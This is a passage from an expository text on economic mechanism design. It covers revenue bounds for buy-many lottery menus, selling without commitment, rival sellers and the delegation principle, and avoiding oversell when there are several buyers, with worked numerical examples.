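This condition excludes the menus behind the largest revenue gaps. In the earlier table of eight lotteries, both goods together cost 10 million, but a buyer could get them separately for 1,000 and 10,000. Briest and colleagues proved that, with k goods and a unit-demand buyer under buy-many, lotteries earn at most on the order of log k times as much as item prices. Chawla and colleagues extended this bound to buyers who value combinations of goods in any way, provided that extra goods never reduce a combination's value, and to any correlation between values.

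The proof starts with a buyer who buys the same entry repeatedly until they get good i. If the entry costs p and contains good i with probability qᵢ, the buyer pays p/qᵢ on average. Let sᵢ be the lowest such average cost on the menu. A buyer never has to pay more on average for a set of goods than the sum of their sᵢ. Each entry's price p is also at least qᵢsᵢ for every good i in it, so p is at least 1/k of the sum of qᵢsᵢ over those goods. The item prices sᵢ are therefore within a factor of k of the menu's prices.

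The seller then multiplies all the item prices by one random factor between 1/(2k) and 1. About log k doublings cover this range, so with probability about 1/log k, the buyer's original choice now costs at least half its old price. The buyer might switch to something much cheaper, but Chawla and colleagues show that average revenue is still at least on the order of 1/log k of the original.

No mechanism with a short description does better in the worst case. For some additive buyers, even menus without randomness earn on the order of log k times as much as any mechanism whose description is not nearly exponential in k^(1/6). The upper bound of order log k also explains why, as Briest and colleagues showed earlier, the best buy-many menu for a unit-demand buyer is as hard to approximate as the best item prices. A good approximation to one would give a good approximation to the other.

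In return, the seller's best revenue is less sensitive to small changes in the buyer's values. According to *Menu-size Complexity and Revenue Continuity of Buy-many Mechanisms*, if every value changes by at most a fraction ε, the best buy-many revenue falls by at most a fraction of order ε^(1/6)·k^(1/2)·(log k)^(1/6). Under buy-one, an arbitrarily small percentage change in values can reduce the best revenue from infinite to finite.

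### New offers after a refusal

A buyer who expects a better menu later may wait instead of choosing from the one posted now. Suppose the buyer values a single good at 4 or 10 with equal probability. The seller can sell today or tomorrow, and a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today to both of them. A seller who can commit to tomorrow's price in advance charges 10 on both days and earns 5 on average.

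Suppose the seller cannot commit and every high type buys today. The seller would then infer from a refusal that the buyer's value is 4, and would charge 4 tomorrow. A high type who foresees this gains 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 by waiting, so pays at most 4.6 today. Revenue is ½ × 4.6 + ½ × 0.9 × 4 = 4.1.

The seller can do better by learning less. If only a third of the high types buy at 10 today, 40% of the buyers left tomorrow are high types. Charging 10 tomorrow earns 4 on average, the same as charging 4, so the seller has no reason to cut the price and high types have no reason to wait. Revenue is 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 0.9 × 4, or about 4.67. The seller still loses 0.33 because it can't commit.

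An ordinary direct mechanism cannot produce this outcome, because an honest report reveals the buyer's value to the seller, who would use it tomorrow. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) instead uses a mechanism that receives the buyer's report privately and shows the seller only today's outcome and an updated belief about the buyer's type. In the example, a buyer who reports 10 gets the good for 10 with probability 1/3. Otherwise there is no sale, and the seller learns only that the buyer has a 40% chance of being a high type. The belief must be correct given how the mechanism works.

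Doval and Skreta prove that mechanisms of this form can produce every equilibrium outcome, with the buyer always taking part and reporting honestly. The seller then faces the usual incentive and participation constraints, and each later offer must also be the seller's best one given what the seller believes at that point. The final outcome still corresponds to a menu, since no buyer type prefers another type's outcome to its own, but the seller can no longer choose freely among menus.

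Posted prices remain optimal when the buyer has two possible values and there is no last period, as Doval and Skreta (2019) show in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*. The price changes over time because the seller learns from each refusal. In their earlier paper, which has a continuum of values and two periods, rationing can earn strictly more than posted prices by leaving some willing buyers without the good today. Customers who wait for the next clearance sale are a sign that a seller has this problem.

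### Rival sellers

With several sellers, the buyer's choice from one menu can depend on what the other sellers offer. When it does, a report of the buyer's values omits information the seller needs. Entries that nobody picks can also matter, so the earlier advice to delete them no longer holds.

*The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives an example with two sellers and one buyer whose type everyone knows. Each seller's deal with the buyer can be A, B or C. The table shows three of the nine combinations.

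| Seller 1's deal | Seller 2's deal | Seller 1 gets | Seller 2 gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | A | 5 | −1 | 10 |

If each seller offers the menu {B, C}, the buyer takes B from both. If seller 2 offers only A instead, the buyer takes C from seller 1 and seller 2 gets −1, so seller 2 prefers to keep offering {B, C}. If seller 1 removed C because nobody chose it, seller 2 would switch to A and get 2. In a direct mechanism, the buyer has only one type to report and so cannot tell seller 1 about the switch. Direct mechanisms therefore cannot support the outcome where both deals are B.

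Menus still suffice with several sellers, because the sellers and the buyer care about messages only for the lotteries they lead to. Each seller can therefore replace any communication procedure with the set of lotteries that the buyer could reach through it. Martimort and Stole call this result the delegation principle. Michael Peters independently proved a closely related result, and Galperti (2012), in *Common Agency with Informed Principals*, calls it the "menu theorem".

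A seller can find the best response to a rival's menu by first computing the most each buyer type could gain by combining a given entry with the rival's offers. These gains define a new utility function for the buyer, which the seller uses to solve a one-seller problem. The rival's menu also determines each type's outside option in that problem. The menus must include even the entries that the buyer takes only when a seller deviates.

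One of the result's two known limits, shown by Galperti, is that it fails if the sellers have private information of their own. A seller may need to reveal something through the choice of procedure, but two procedures that reveal different things can lead to the same menu. When the buyer makes the final choice, letting each seller send the buyer a private message along with the menu solves this problem.

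The other limit concerns markets with at least two buyers. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) let sellers tell different buyers different things about how their mechanisms work, as when an auctioneer discloses a reserve price to only some bidders. These private disclosures can support outcomes that no publicly announced mechanism can, and also protect a seller against rivals' threats. Attar and colleagues prove a new revelation principle for this setting, in which each buyer reports a type and the private signals received from the other sellers. Their finding does not contradict the menu theorem, because a seller with a single buyer cannot tell different buyers different things.

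### Several buyers

If honesty is each buyer's best choice whatever the others report, each buyer faces a menu that depends only on the others' reports. Dobzinski (2018) states the principle in this form for auctions of several goods in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*. Chawla and colleagues describe randomised mechanisms for several unit-demand buyers in the same way, with menus of lotteries. The seller must also be able to deliver all the buyers' chosen entries at once.

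Suppose a seller has one painting and offers it to each of two buyers for 5. Each menu is incentive compatible and individually rational on its own, but if both buyers value the painting at 8, both will choose to buy it, and the seller has only one. The seller must check lotteries for the same problem. She can't give each buyer a 60% chance of getting the painting, because the chances add up to 120%. She can give each a 50% chance, but only if a single draw decides between them. With a separate coin toss for each buyer, both would win a quarter of the time.

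A second-price auction avoids overselling by making each buyer's price equal to the other's bid. If the values are 8 and 6, the first buyer faces a price of 6 and buys, while the second faces a price of 8 and does not. If both values are 8, both buyers are indifferent, and letting each choose separately could sell the painting twice or not at all. The seller therefore needs one tie-breaking rule for both buyers.

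Tie-breaking rules can be the hardest part of a mechanism. Dobzinski constructs a two-buyer mechanism in which one bit is enough to identify the menu a buyer faces, but breaking ties requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods.
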